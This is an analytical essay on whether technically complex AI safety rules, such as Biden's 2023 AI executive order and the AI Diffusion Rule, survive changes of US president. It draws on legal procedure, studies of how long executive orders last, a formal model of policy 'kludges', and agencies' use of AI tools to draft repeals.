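# Does technical complexity make AI safety regulations durable across changes of government?

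## The claim, the kinds of rule, and what "complex" and "durable" mean

US federal AI policy comes mostly from the executive branch because Congress has struggled to pass AI legislation. A new president can therefore keep, weaken or cancel a predecessor's AI policy. A common claim is that dense, technical safety rules are more likely to survive a change of president than broad declarations are.

Two events in January 2025 seem to support the claim that technical complexity makes AI safety regulations durable. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked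 it in one line, item (ggg), of a list of 78 orders and memoranda. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect. That rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and for the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numerical parameters that encode a model's abilities. Trump's list did not include the rule, and it remained in effect.

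The strongest form of the claim is that a dense technical rule is harder to remove than a broad presidential order, which the next president can withdraw in a day. Before a new government can remove the rule, officials have to understand it, decide which parts to keep, write a replacement, answer objections and defend the result in court. That takes expertise and years, and an administration has only four years. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published much of this argument early in Trump's first term. *Why Trump can't undo the regulatory state so easily* pointed to the slow procedure for repeal, to the career civil servants who would have to carry it out after years spent building the rules, and to judges who expect evidence. But these obstacles apply to a one-paragraph regulation as well as to a hundred-page one, so the claim about complexity has to add something to the Brookings argument.

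### From guidance to statute

Agency guidance is the least formal instrument. Agencies write it to explain how they read a law or plan to use their discretion, and it generally lacks the force of law (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks*, 2025). An agency can usually withdraw it without any public procedure (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Transitions*, 2024). One example is the Commerce Department's 2025 advice on AI chips, which lists warning signs that a buyer may be diverting chips to China.

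An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and any later president can revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power. The procedural law that governs agencies does not directly apply to the president, so a president can revoke an order without a comment period or published reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes one policy, on what federal contractors must tell employees about union membership, that was reversed in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each time after the presidency changed party.

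An interim final rule is a regulation that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. Agencies may issue one when an exception to the normal procedure applies, such as in an emergency. Despite its name, an interim final rule stays in force until the agency replaces it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count in which agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim rules they had published since the early 1990s. The AI Diffusion Rule is an interim final rule. The issuing agency can undo an interim final rule by writing another rule, and Congress can cancel a recent one by simple majorities and the president's signature under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996. An agency must generally repeal a rule by the procedure it used to issue it. This makes interim final rules less durable, because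 if an agency could lawfully skip prior comment when it made a rule, its successors can often skip it when they repeal the rule.

A final rule is usually one that an agency has completed after taking public comments and has published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It binds people as a statute does. The agency can repeal it through a new rulemaking, Congress can override it through ordinary legislation or the Congressional Review Act (CRA), and a court can strike it down. The president can order an agency to begin a repeal but cannot lawfully repeal the rule just by signing an order.

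The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to make such rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, usually takes comments for 30 to 90 days, answers the significant ones and publishes a final text with its reasons. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules both as proposals and in final form, and each review can take up to 90 days. The final text must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that changes the rule too much after proposing it may have to start again. The Act defines rulemaking to include repeal, so a new government faces the same steps as the old one, though it can try to avoid them. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped notice and comment for roughly 31% of the final rules they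 issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025.

Courts enforce this procedure. A court may strike down a rule, or the repeal of a rule, if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, violated the constitution, skipped a required procedure or acted "arbitrarily or capriciously", according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). To apply the last test, a court checks whether the agency gave adequate reasons on the record before it. The Reagan administration failed this test when it tried to repeal a seatbelt rule from the Carter years. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts applied it to agencies that had paused approvals for wind energy, and held that a president's instruction was not a sufficient explanation. Lawsuits are slow, however, so a repeal that takes effect immediately may achieve its purpose before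 a judge rules on it.

Statutes are at the formal end of the range. Only Congress can pass, amend or repeal one, though courts can hold it unconstitutional. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a November 2026 paper on AI governance, offers the main rival to the complexity claim, which is that a protection's legal form decides how long it lasts. The paper contrasts the European Union, which put its AI duties in legislation, with Canada, where people's means of challenging automated decisions rest on a directive that the executive can amend. But EU legislators have since deferred the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027, so a statute's requirements can be delayed even while it remains in force. The paper also reports that executive measures to make AI use visible persisted across administrations, which counts against the view that legal form alone decides durability.

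### Four senses of "complex"

Ruhl and Katz (2015) observe that most Americans find the tax code too complex, then ask how anyone would prove it. Proving it is hard partly because "complex" covers several properties that need not occur together. *The Illusion of Simplicity* (Wright, 2000), for example, treats the cost of compliance as a separate dimension. Four properties are worth separating when assessing durability: length, specialised content, entanglement and compliance effort.

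Length is the easiest kind of complexity to measure, and it probably protects a rule the least. One supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule has at least eighteen numbered paragraphs, and BIS gave three of them a later compliance date than the rest. But an official can revoke a long text in one short sentence, as Trump did with the 2023 order.

Specialised content is material that a reader needs technical training to judge. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, controlled the weights of models above a certain threshold of computing power, which served as a proxy for capability. Changing that threshold sensibly requires some knowledge of how developers train models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out that the 2023 executive order used the same proxy. That order was still revoked in a day, so its specialised content did not protect it. If such content protects a rule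 at all, it must do so through a procedure that forces the repealing agency to engage with it, and an executive order has no such procedure.

Entanglement is dependence between provisions, so that deleting one damages others that the repealing government wants to keep. The AI Diffusion Rule built on a long series of earlier chip controls, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). It rewrote existing licence requirements and exceptions as well as adding new ones. A government that supports the older controls therefore cannot just delete the new text, because it has to decide what wording should replace it. Researchers often use cross-references between laws to measure entanglement. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, cites work by Hurka and Haag which found that policy complexity significantly affects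 how long EU legislative negotiations last. That finding does not establish whether complexity also slows repeal.

Compliance effort is the work a rule requires of the people it binds. Part of that work is finding out which requirements apply, since, as *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) describes, they are scattered across statutes, agency rules, guidance and standards. The rest is meeting them. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most countries outside a group of 18 close allies faced caps on chip imports, and providers who wanted to exceed the caps had to meet security standards and accept strict reporting duties. Compliance effort can make a rule more durable or less. A company that has already paid for compliance may want the rule to stay, if only because its competitors must pay too, while one that has not yet paid has a strong reason to lobby for repeal. In April 2025, before the AI Diffusion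 Rule's main compliance date, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it because of its "burdensome constraints on US companies". Complexity itself became an argument for repeal when BIS later called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

### Three levels of "durable"

Durability also has three senses, and a policy can last in one but not another. In the weakest sense, the rule's text stays in force. In a stronger sense, the agency also enforces it. In the third sense, the rule's aims and methods may persist in whatever replaces it, even if the original wording disappears.

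The AI Diffusion Rule was durable at the level of text for at least sixteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The rule was not durable at the level of enforcement. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), also reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before compliance with most of the requirements was due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. A chip rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026, under Trump, is a better example of durability at the level of substance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this rule restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going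 to several groups of countries and added requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Control of chip exports by destination, a method the Biden administration had relied on, continued under a president of the other party.

Whether a rule counts as durable can depend on the level at which it is judged. In May 2026 the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but a chip exporter would have said it had ended a year earlier. Congress can create the same split by barring an agency from spending money on enforcement, which leaves the rule legally in effect. Brookings noted in 2017 that courts and other actors find weak enforcement harder to counter than formal repeal. Supporters of the complexity claim need to address this problem, because if complexity makes repeal hard but leaves non-enforcement easy, it may only lead a new government to stop enforcing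 a rule instead of repealing it.

### What would count as evidence

The January 2025 contrast is poor evidence because the two policies differed in legal form as well as complexity. Form alone predicts the outcome, since a president can cancel an order with a signature but cannot lawfully cancel a regulation that way. A fair test compares complex and simple rules of the same legal form, issued at about the same time and with similar political support. The claim is supported if the complex rules last longer.

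Each condition removes a rival explanation. Timing matters because Congress can use the CRA against rules from the last months of a presidency, however they were drafted. Political support matters because a rule will survive, whether simple or complex, if industry and both parties accept it or if nobody cares enough to attack it. A repeal that no one challenges is also little evidence of how a simple rule would fare if its repeal were contested. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a definition of "showerhead" that limited water flow, a week after Trump ordered it to, with no comment period and no reasoning beyond the order. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost every showerhead on sale already met the standard.

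The results could also count against the claim in several ways. If simple final rules last as long as complex ones, their durability comes from notice and comment rather than complexity. If complex rules stay in the code but agencies stop enforcing them sooner, the claim holds for the text but not for the people the rules were supposed to protect. If complex rules are removed sooner because the burden they impose creates opponents, complexity makes rules less durable. Clean comparisons will be scarce because agencies probably write their longest and most technical rules where the most money is at stake. High stakes attract well-funded opponents and defenders, and either group may determine whether a rule survives, regardless of its complexity.

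## Revoking an executive order

Some executive orders are long and technical, so they help separate the effect of complexity from the effect of legal form. Executive Order 14110, the AI order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, fills more than thirty pages of the Federal Register, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Its most demanding provision required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological data. Companies had to disclose their training plans and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

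### From signature to review

Revoking the order required no technical knowledge. Trump's list identified it by number, and nobody drafting the list had to judge whether 10^26 operations was a sensible threshold.

Cancelling an executive order withdraws the president's instruction, but whatever agencies have already done to carry it out stays in place until someone acts against it. Undoing that work was harder than revoking the order itself, and Trump took two further steps to do it. A regulatory freeze, also issued in the first days of the term, stopped agencies from proposing new rules, or acting on published ones that had not yet taken effect, until the new administration had reviewed them. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a second AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It told senior technology officials to review what agencies had done under Order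 14110 and to suspend or revoke whatever did not "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

According to Robusto in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, career staff customarily stop taking on new work during such a review, wind down whatever the reviewers object to, and return to normal only when the new administration reaffirms a programme. A programme can therefore stall before anyone has decided against it. Complexity probably slowed this stage, because Order 14110 contained more than a dozen directives on guidance alone and reviewers had to judge each product separately. But a slow review does little to protect a programme if its work is stalled in the meantime.

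### What became of the order's products

Documents that agencies had already finished were the safest. One was a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Robusto expected such work to survive unless the new administration objected to something specific. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did raise a narrow objection, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the guide supplements. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, so a hostile government loses little by leaving it in place.

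The substance of the guidance on how federal agencies may use AI survived, though its text was replaced. Biden's Office of Management and Budget had restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, and Trump's second order gave the office 60 days to revise those restrictions. The replacement memo of April 2025 merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" but kept the requirement for testing before deployment and the chief AI officer in each agency.

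Revoking Order 14110 did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tests advanced models. NIST described the institute as established "following" the order, but the Commerce Department had set it up under powers the department already held. More than 45 companies, universities, nonprofits and trade groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had also asked Congress to write the institute into law. In January 2025 Robusto predicted that it would get at least a new name stressing innovation, and in June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

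The institute continued its main activity, testing AI models, under the new name. In 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. CAISI renegotiated both to fit Trump's priorities and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a new order on frontier models, the most capable ones. It sets up a voluntary framework that could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), traced CAISI's testing process to the Biden administration and suggested that the new framework might build on it.

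It is hard to judge from outside how much of the original programme remains. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The office has kept its job but lost some independence, so the programme has at best partly survived.

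The revoked order had created the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which the National Science Foundation gives researchers computing power, data and models. Robusto expected staff to continue existing projects until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, but perhaps not to admit new ones. The Action Plan of July 2025 then called for a lasting operation to build on the pilot, so the new administration supported this programme too.

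The compulsory part of Order 14110, developers' duty to report to the government, lapsed when the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to establish regular reporting but never finished it. Trump's 2026 framework also covers what the government may learn about new models, but it depends on developers' consent. Testing of frontier models therefore survived the change of president without the legal obligation on developers. For a claim about safety regulation, the loss of that obligation matters more than the survival of the office.

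### How long executive orders usually last

Order 14110 was prominent and partisan, so it may be a poor guide to executive orders in general. The standard study is by Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, who analysed the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower, a political scientist, used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An order counts as alive until a president revokes it, and the analysis estimates what raises or lowers its risk of revocation in each year. The version Thrower used, the Cox model, can be written as

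h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk an order faces at age t, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each x is a feature of the order or of the political climate, and its β measures how strongly that feature affects the risk. A positive β means a shorter expected life for the order.

In the results, orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president was ideologically distant from the one who had signed them. They were less likely to be revoked if the signing president had faced a Congress controlled by the other party, if a recent statute supported them, or if they concerned foreign policy. Thrower suggests that presidents facing a hostile Congress write more moderate orders to avoid retaliation, which leaves their successors less to object to.

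Some of Thrower's results are not robust. Lowande and Poznansky rebuilt the data in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found 65 orders whose revocation Thrower had credited to the wrong president, mostly because the data were measured by calendar year. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar, but the effect of a given political condition could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero depending on which control variables they included. The finding about disagreement between presidents held up best. It is also the most relevant to January 2025, when a president took over from an opponent whose AI policy he had campaigned against.

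*Between Two Fires* (2023), a follow-up study by Thrower, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013 and uses the logarithm of an order's word count as a crude proxy for its complexity. Presidents amended and revoked longer orders more often. The coefficient was 0.35 for amendment and 0.10 for revocation, both statistically significant at the 1% level, after controls for press coverage and for how much the public cared about the issue.

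This comparison is close to the one needed to test the claim, because every document in the sample has the same legal form, but the result is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Word count is a weak measure of complexity. It misses specialised content and entanglement, and a longer order probably does more things, which gives a successor more to dislike. The larger coefficient for amendment is consistent with presidents often editing a long order and keeping the rest, but nothing here suggests that length protects an order from revocation.

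### Alive on paper

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) nevertheless examined nearly 6,500 executive orders that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that about 75% had never been revoked. The baseline chance that an order would be revoked in the presidential term after it was issued was only 11%, and an opposing successor raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Some revocations had little to do with party conflict, since about 29% of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them.

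The 75% figure overstates how much policy survives, because many orders remain in force only because nobody has bothered to cancel them. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House described every one as obsolete or inactive. Until then each had counted as a surviving order. Lowande and Poznansky call such orders "alive" on paper, though they had long since served their purpose. The mass revocation also makes policy reversal look more common than it was, because the data count the removal of these obsolete orders as revocations.

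Presidents may also now revoke their predecessors' orders more often than the historical average. *Between Two Fires* counts nine of George W. Bush's orders that Barack Obama rescinded in 2009, and eleven of Obama's that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017. Trump's January 2025 list of revocations was several times longer, though it also included memoranda. Average survival rates since 1937 may therefore be of little help to an AI company trying to predict what the next president will do to a prominent order.

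### Effects that outlast the order

An order can also resist revocation, or still matter afterward, if it has changed something that a later order cannot reverse. Lowande and Poznansky classed an order as having "immutable" outcomes if it released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff. Presidents had revoked 21% of those orders, compared with 30% of the rest. The gap persisted after controls, at about 6.6 percentage points in the following term. Orders with immutable outcomes also tended to be rated more significant, so triviality does not explain their durability.

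Their clearest example is an order that Trump did revoke. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military surplus from local police forces. The Defense Department had no use for much of the returned equipment and scrapped a good deal of it. Soldiers blew up Michigan's old armoured vehicles in target practice at a National Guard site. Trump cancelled the policy in 2017, but the value of controlled equipment in police hands still fell, from about $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's term to $1.13 billion by the end of 2018.

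Order 14110 had few effects of this sort. Most of it directed agencies to write guidance or propose rules, and the study does not count an order as immutable if it asks for recommendations or sets up a process that may later change something. Such orders have become the norm, and only about one in five executive orders since the Reagan years has had immediate consequences for government assets or staff.

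Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that some presidential policies last for a different reason, which is that a policy can create its own defenders. In Foster's two-stage model, rival interest groups spend money to pull politicians towards their side. A president acting alone can move policy only a limited distance, while Congress can move it as far as it likes, so strong groups get legislation and weak ones settle for an executive measure. When an opposing government arrives in the second stage, the weak group usually loses its policy, unless the measure has made the group richer or more influential in the meantime.

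The model implies that statutes may last partly because the groups strong enough to win them are still strong when someone tries to repeal them. Foster does not deny that laws are also harder to reverse, and the model cannot show how much of the difference each cause explains.

Foster contrasts the ban on funding foreign organisations that promote access to abortion, which presidents have repeatedly cancelled and restored as the White House changed party, with a policy that survived in practice. Obama's Justice Department had chosen to mostly leave state-legal cannabis alone. By the time Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the cannabis memos in January 2018, Colorado's industry was producing jobs and tax revenue. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from the state who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, blocked about 20 Justice Department nominations for three months until the administration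 promised not to interfere. As of January 2020 there was no clear sign that federal enforcement against the protected businesses had resumed. The memos were internal guidance, which is easier to withdraw than an executive order, and they were not technically complex. But one favourable case doesn't show how often policies survive this way, and cannabis had been gaining ground in the states before the memos appeared.

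Foster's argument fits the AI order fairly well. Developers and researchers valued the institute's testing and had lobbied for it, while the reporting duty burdened a few companies, none of which had an obvious reason to defend it. Some Republicans in Congress had also attacked the use of the Defense Production Act. Lobbying is not the only possible explanation, though, since by 2026 the Trump administration had its own reasons to want early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

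The claim is too pessimistic about executive orders in general but about right for its intended case, a prominent order from the other party that works only as long as the government keeps enforcing it. Technical detail did not save Order 14110. An advocate who wanted a safety measure to survive as an executive order would have done better to get the testing agreements signed and the office staffed early, and to win over some of the companies, than to add more thresholds.

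## Why a complex rule might be harder to undo

Trump could revoke Order 14110 without anyone having to work through its contents. An agency that repeals a regulation by the normal procedure must address its contents, so complexity is more likely to matter. It could make repeal harder by tying provisions the new government dislikes to others it wants to keep. Understanding the old rule, answering its reasoning and drafting a replacement could also take more work.

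### Patching or deleting

Kawai, Lang and Li (2018) formalise the entanglement argument in *Political Kludges*. In their model, two parties alternate in power at random times. A policy is a set of provisions, each favouring one party. Its position is the number of provisions favouring one party minus the number favouring the other, and its complexity is the total number of provisions. A "kludge" is a provision that a party adds to offset an old one without deleting it.

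Each party wants policy close to its own ideal position, and both dislike complexity. A party's payoff at any moment is

u = −z × |p − p*| − c

Here p is the policy's current position, p* is the party's ideal position, and c is the total number of provisions. The party's zeal is z, which is assumed to be greater than 1. A party with z = 3 would accept up to three extra provisions to move policy one step closer to its ideal.

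In the model, the party in power has a limited capacity to add or delete provisions. It can choose exactly what to add but not exactly what to delete, because provisions rely on one another and removing one removes others. The main version of the model assumes that deletions match the mix of existing provisions. If the party opposes 60% of the existing provisions, then 60% of those it deletes will be ones it opposes and 40% will be ones it wanted to keep.

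Suppose a new government inherits a policy on the wrong side of its ideal. Adding one welcome provision moves policy a step closer, which is worth z, and increases complexity, which costs 1, so the net gain is z − 1. Deleting one provision reduces complexity, which is worth 1. On average it also moves policy d steps closer, where d is the unwelcome share of the provisions minus the welcome share, so the net gain is 1 + zd. Deleting is the better choice when 1 + zd is larger than z − 1, which simplifies to

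d > 1 − 2/z

This condition is the core of the paper's Proposition 1a. With z = 3 the threshold is 1/3, and adding a provision always gains 2. For a rule of 100 provisions, the choice then depends on how many of them are unwelcome:

| Unwelcome | Welcome | d | Gain from deleting one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | Delete |
| 67 | 33 | 0.34 | 2.02 | Delete |
| 66 | 34 | 0.32 | 1.96 | Patch |
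| 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.60 | Patch |

Length does not affect the choice. A rule with 1,000 wholly unwelcome provisions has the same d as a rule with 100, and the government deletes both. In the model, the longer rule takes more time to delete because capacity is limited, but a real agency can rescind a whole rule with one instruction. The 60/40 rule is protected by the 40 provisions that the new government would want to keep.

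That protection covers only the text. A government that patches the 60/40 rule can add 20 provisions of its own, which leaves 60 on each side. All the old provisions remain, but the policy as a whole no longer leans in the direction the original drafters wanted. Supporters of a safety rule would probably regard that as a defeat.

The model predicts that the most hostile governments will patch a rule the most, adding provisions instead of deleting them. A government with zeal z = 2 deletes if more than half of the provisions are unwelcome, but one with z = 10 deletes only if more than 90% are. Each added provision moves policy a full step, while each deletion moves it less than that unless everything in the rule is unwelcome, and a very zealous party cares little about how complex the rule becomes. In practice, a president who campaigned against a rule may also want the credit for abolishing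 it, which the payoff function leaves out.

### How much entanglement it takes

Strict proportionality is an extreme assumption. In an appendix, Kawai and colleagues relax it by linking provisions at random, so that deleting one removes only those linked to it. For the 60/40 rule, their formulas imply that patching is better only when provisions have many links. If each provision has links to k others on average, deleting one unwelcome provision removes k more, 40% of them welcome, so the welcome share of everything deleted is 0.4k/(1 + k). With z = 3, patching is better only if that share exceeds one third, which requires k to be greater than 5. With one link per provision, the share is one fifth, and the government would delete.

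A definition or licensing table that a whole rule relies on may well have more than five links, while a free-standing duty, such as a requirement to report test results once a year, usually has few. Many AI safety proposals look more like the reporting duty, so making them longer or more technical would not give them this kind of protection.

The model also describes a whole body of policy that both parties have built up over time, while a new regulation normally comes from one party. One-sided policies do not last in the model, because the party that made them has no reason to add provisions that favour its rival, and the rival deletes provisions when it takes power. Simple policies therefore stay simple, while complex ones tend to grow more complex. A rule in a new field is therefore the most exposed to repeal, since it has no older provisions that the other party values. The AI Diffusion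 Rule was less exposed than most because it rewrote chip controls that Republicans also supported.

Patched text can also be cleared out eventually. Once a party has moved policy to its ideal, its remaining complaint is complexity, so it starts to remove old provisions. Whether it gets that far depends on how long it stays in power. When the parties are evenly matched and zealous, complexity can keep growing only if moving policy from one party's ideal to the other's takes longer than the average spell in office. For example, if the ideals are 40 provisions apart and a government can change five provisions a year, the move takes eight years, so average spells of less than eight years would allow old layers to pile up. Complexity cannot grow without limit if one party's spells are at least three times as long as the other's. Kawai and colleagues think American politics suits kludges because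 power changes hands often and legislation faces many hurdles.

In the paper's model, parties that care about the future push policy past their own ideal, because a successor would then have to move it further to do serious damage. Complexity increases as a side effect. The model treats the density of links as given, so the paper mentions deliberate entanglement only as a suggestion for future work. An official who took the model as advice would therefore make a rule stricter than necessary, which in practice also gives opponents a better reason to attack it.

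*Political Kludges* is a theoretical paper, with no data on how often governments patch or delete rules. It also leaves out the courts and, more importantly for safety rules, the option of not enforcing. A government that dislikes 60 provisions and likes 40 can tell its inspectors to ignore the 60. This is much more precise than deletion, and entanglement is little obstacle unless the provisions the government likes depend on enforcement of the others.

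Harstad, Loeper and two co-authors, however, model legislators who each hold a veto and find that inefficient policy instruments are politically easier to repeal than efficient ones. Their example is environmental regulation, where governments often choose technology standards and quotas over cheaper pollution taxes. Legislators who disagree about regulation accept the inefficient instrument more readily because they expect to be able to repeal it. This theory suggests that a rule is easier to repeal if its complexity mostly consists of extra cost. The two theories are compatible because one concerns links between provisions and the other concerns waste, and a complicated rule can have either or both.

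### Dense writing as a shield

The labour argument has more evidence, though most of it concerns how agencies make rules rather than how later officials undo them. Rachel Potter, a political scientist who once reviewed agencies' draft rules at OIRA, argues that civil servants use their control over procedure to protect rules from the president, Congress and the courts. They can shorten a comment period, hold back a rule until a hostile official has left, or write a rule so that few outsiders will read it closely. Potter calls this last tactic "raising the cost of oversight" in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), and says a technical rule of several hundred pages takes more time and expertise to engage with.

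Potter tested the idea on about 11,000 rules that agencies proposed between 1995 and 2014, using a smaller set of about 2,900 for the writing tests. Potter measured the length of the preamble, which is the explanation an agency publishes with a proposed rule, and the readability of the rule's short summary. Bell reports the results in *Bending the Rules*, a review of Potter's book of the same name. Agencies wrote longer preambles when courts were deciding many cases in their field, and the increase was larger if interest groups opposed the agency. Preambles were also longer when the president or Congress came from the side hostile to the agency, but only if interest groups opposed it too. Summaries became harder to read only when the courts were active, and the effect was modest.

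Bell, a law professor, doubts that these results show concealment. An agency that expects a lawsuit has an honest reason to write a long preamble, because judges strike down rules whose reasoning is thin. That would explain why active courts had the largest effect on length. It would also explain why readability hardly changed, since an agency trying to hide a rule could more easily muddle its summary than add pages to its preamble. An obscure summary would also be a poor defence in court, because the challengers' lawyers point the judge to the weak spots. Bell proposes comparing periods when courts were active with periods when they were quiet, both under a hostile Congress. If preambles grew mainly when courts were active, the courts would be the likelier cause.

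If density works by wearing out busy readers, it should do little to stop a new administration from repealing the rule, because the administration controls the agency and can order the people who wrote the rule to explain it. The companies that want the rule gone have usually paid lawyers to read it already. If agencies instead write long preambles to prepare for court, the preambles may help against repeal, because a repealing agency has to explain why it now rejects the evidence in them. But that protection comes from the evidence, so a short, simple rule with a thorough preamble would have it too.

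Staff can also delay a repeal. In the Brookings article cited earlier, Potter reported that agencies move rules through notice and comment more slowly when the political climate is unfavourable to them, a pattern found in more than 11,000 regulations from 150 agencies. Such delay is probably easier to defend when a rule is complex, because staff can honestly say that more questions need study. Potter concedes that strategic delay is hard to distinguish from sincere delay.

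A new administration can avoid much of this labour by arguing that the old rule was illegal from the start. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes an October 2025 memo in which OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of economic analyses. He also told them to identify "facially unlawful" rules and repeal them without notice and comment. OIRA promised to review those repeals within 14 days, and other deregulatory actions within 28 days if they had a factual record. The previous limit was 120 days. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, warned that the change would reduce analytical rigour. A rule's technical content offers no protection against the argument that the statute doesn't let the agency regulate the subject at all, because a lawyer can make that argument without knowing whether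 the rule's thresholds are sensible.

### AI tools that draft repeals

Since 2025 several agencies have tried to use AI to reduce the labour of repealing rules. The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up on his first day back in office to cut and modernise government. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a DOGE slide deck that leaked in July 2025 proposed using AI to analyse more than 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026, on the grounds that no statute required them. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, add that DOGE expected to save 93% of the hours this work would normally take. It allotted twelve minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

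The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tested the approach with a tool called SweetREX. According to *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, DOGE said in a presentation that HUD had used AI to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections". DOGE also said in the presentation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the tool to write all of its deregulations. FedScoop reported from internal documents that a presentation at HUD described eliminating a regulation as "the default case".

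According to HUD's instructions to its reviewers, released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the tool focuses on deletions, and people should make major revisions, replacements and additions in the drafts themselves. Reviewers worked through a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation per row. They could enter changes in certain cells, explaining them as they would to a co-worker, and a language model wrote the changes into a draft proposal or final rule. In the kludge model, this helps most with a rule that the government wholly rejects, which was already the easiest kind to remove. For a rule that the government half wants, the hard part is the replacement, which HUD left to people. Because reviewers worked section by section, they probably also had to notice for themselves when deleting one section would break another.

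ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to get from an idea to a complete draft rule, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. One employee recalled a presenter saying that most of the text in the preambles of the department's rules is "word salad", which Gemini can produce. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* added that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Preamble length was one of Potter's two measures of inaccessibility. If a model can write a long preamble in minutes, and summarise someone else's just as fast, a longer preamble adds very little work for either the agency or its readers.

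The tools have not yet produced repeals on the scale DOGE promised. Ascher and Lewis wrote that the "avalanche" of proposals DOGE expected to reach OIRA in autumn 2025 had yet to appear. They also quote DOGE's former general counsel as saying that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts for substantial work after using the tools. Some of the early output was poor, and TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* describes a case in which the tool misinterpreted complex legal language. Several agencies have focused on the less controversial job of sorting public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

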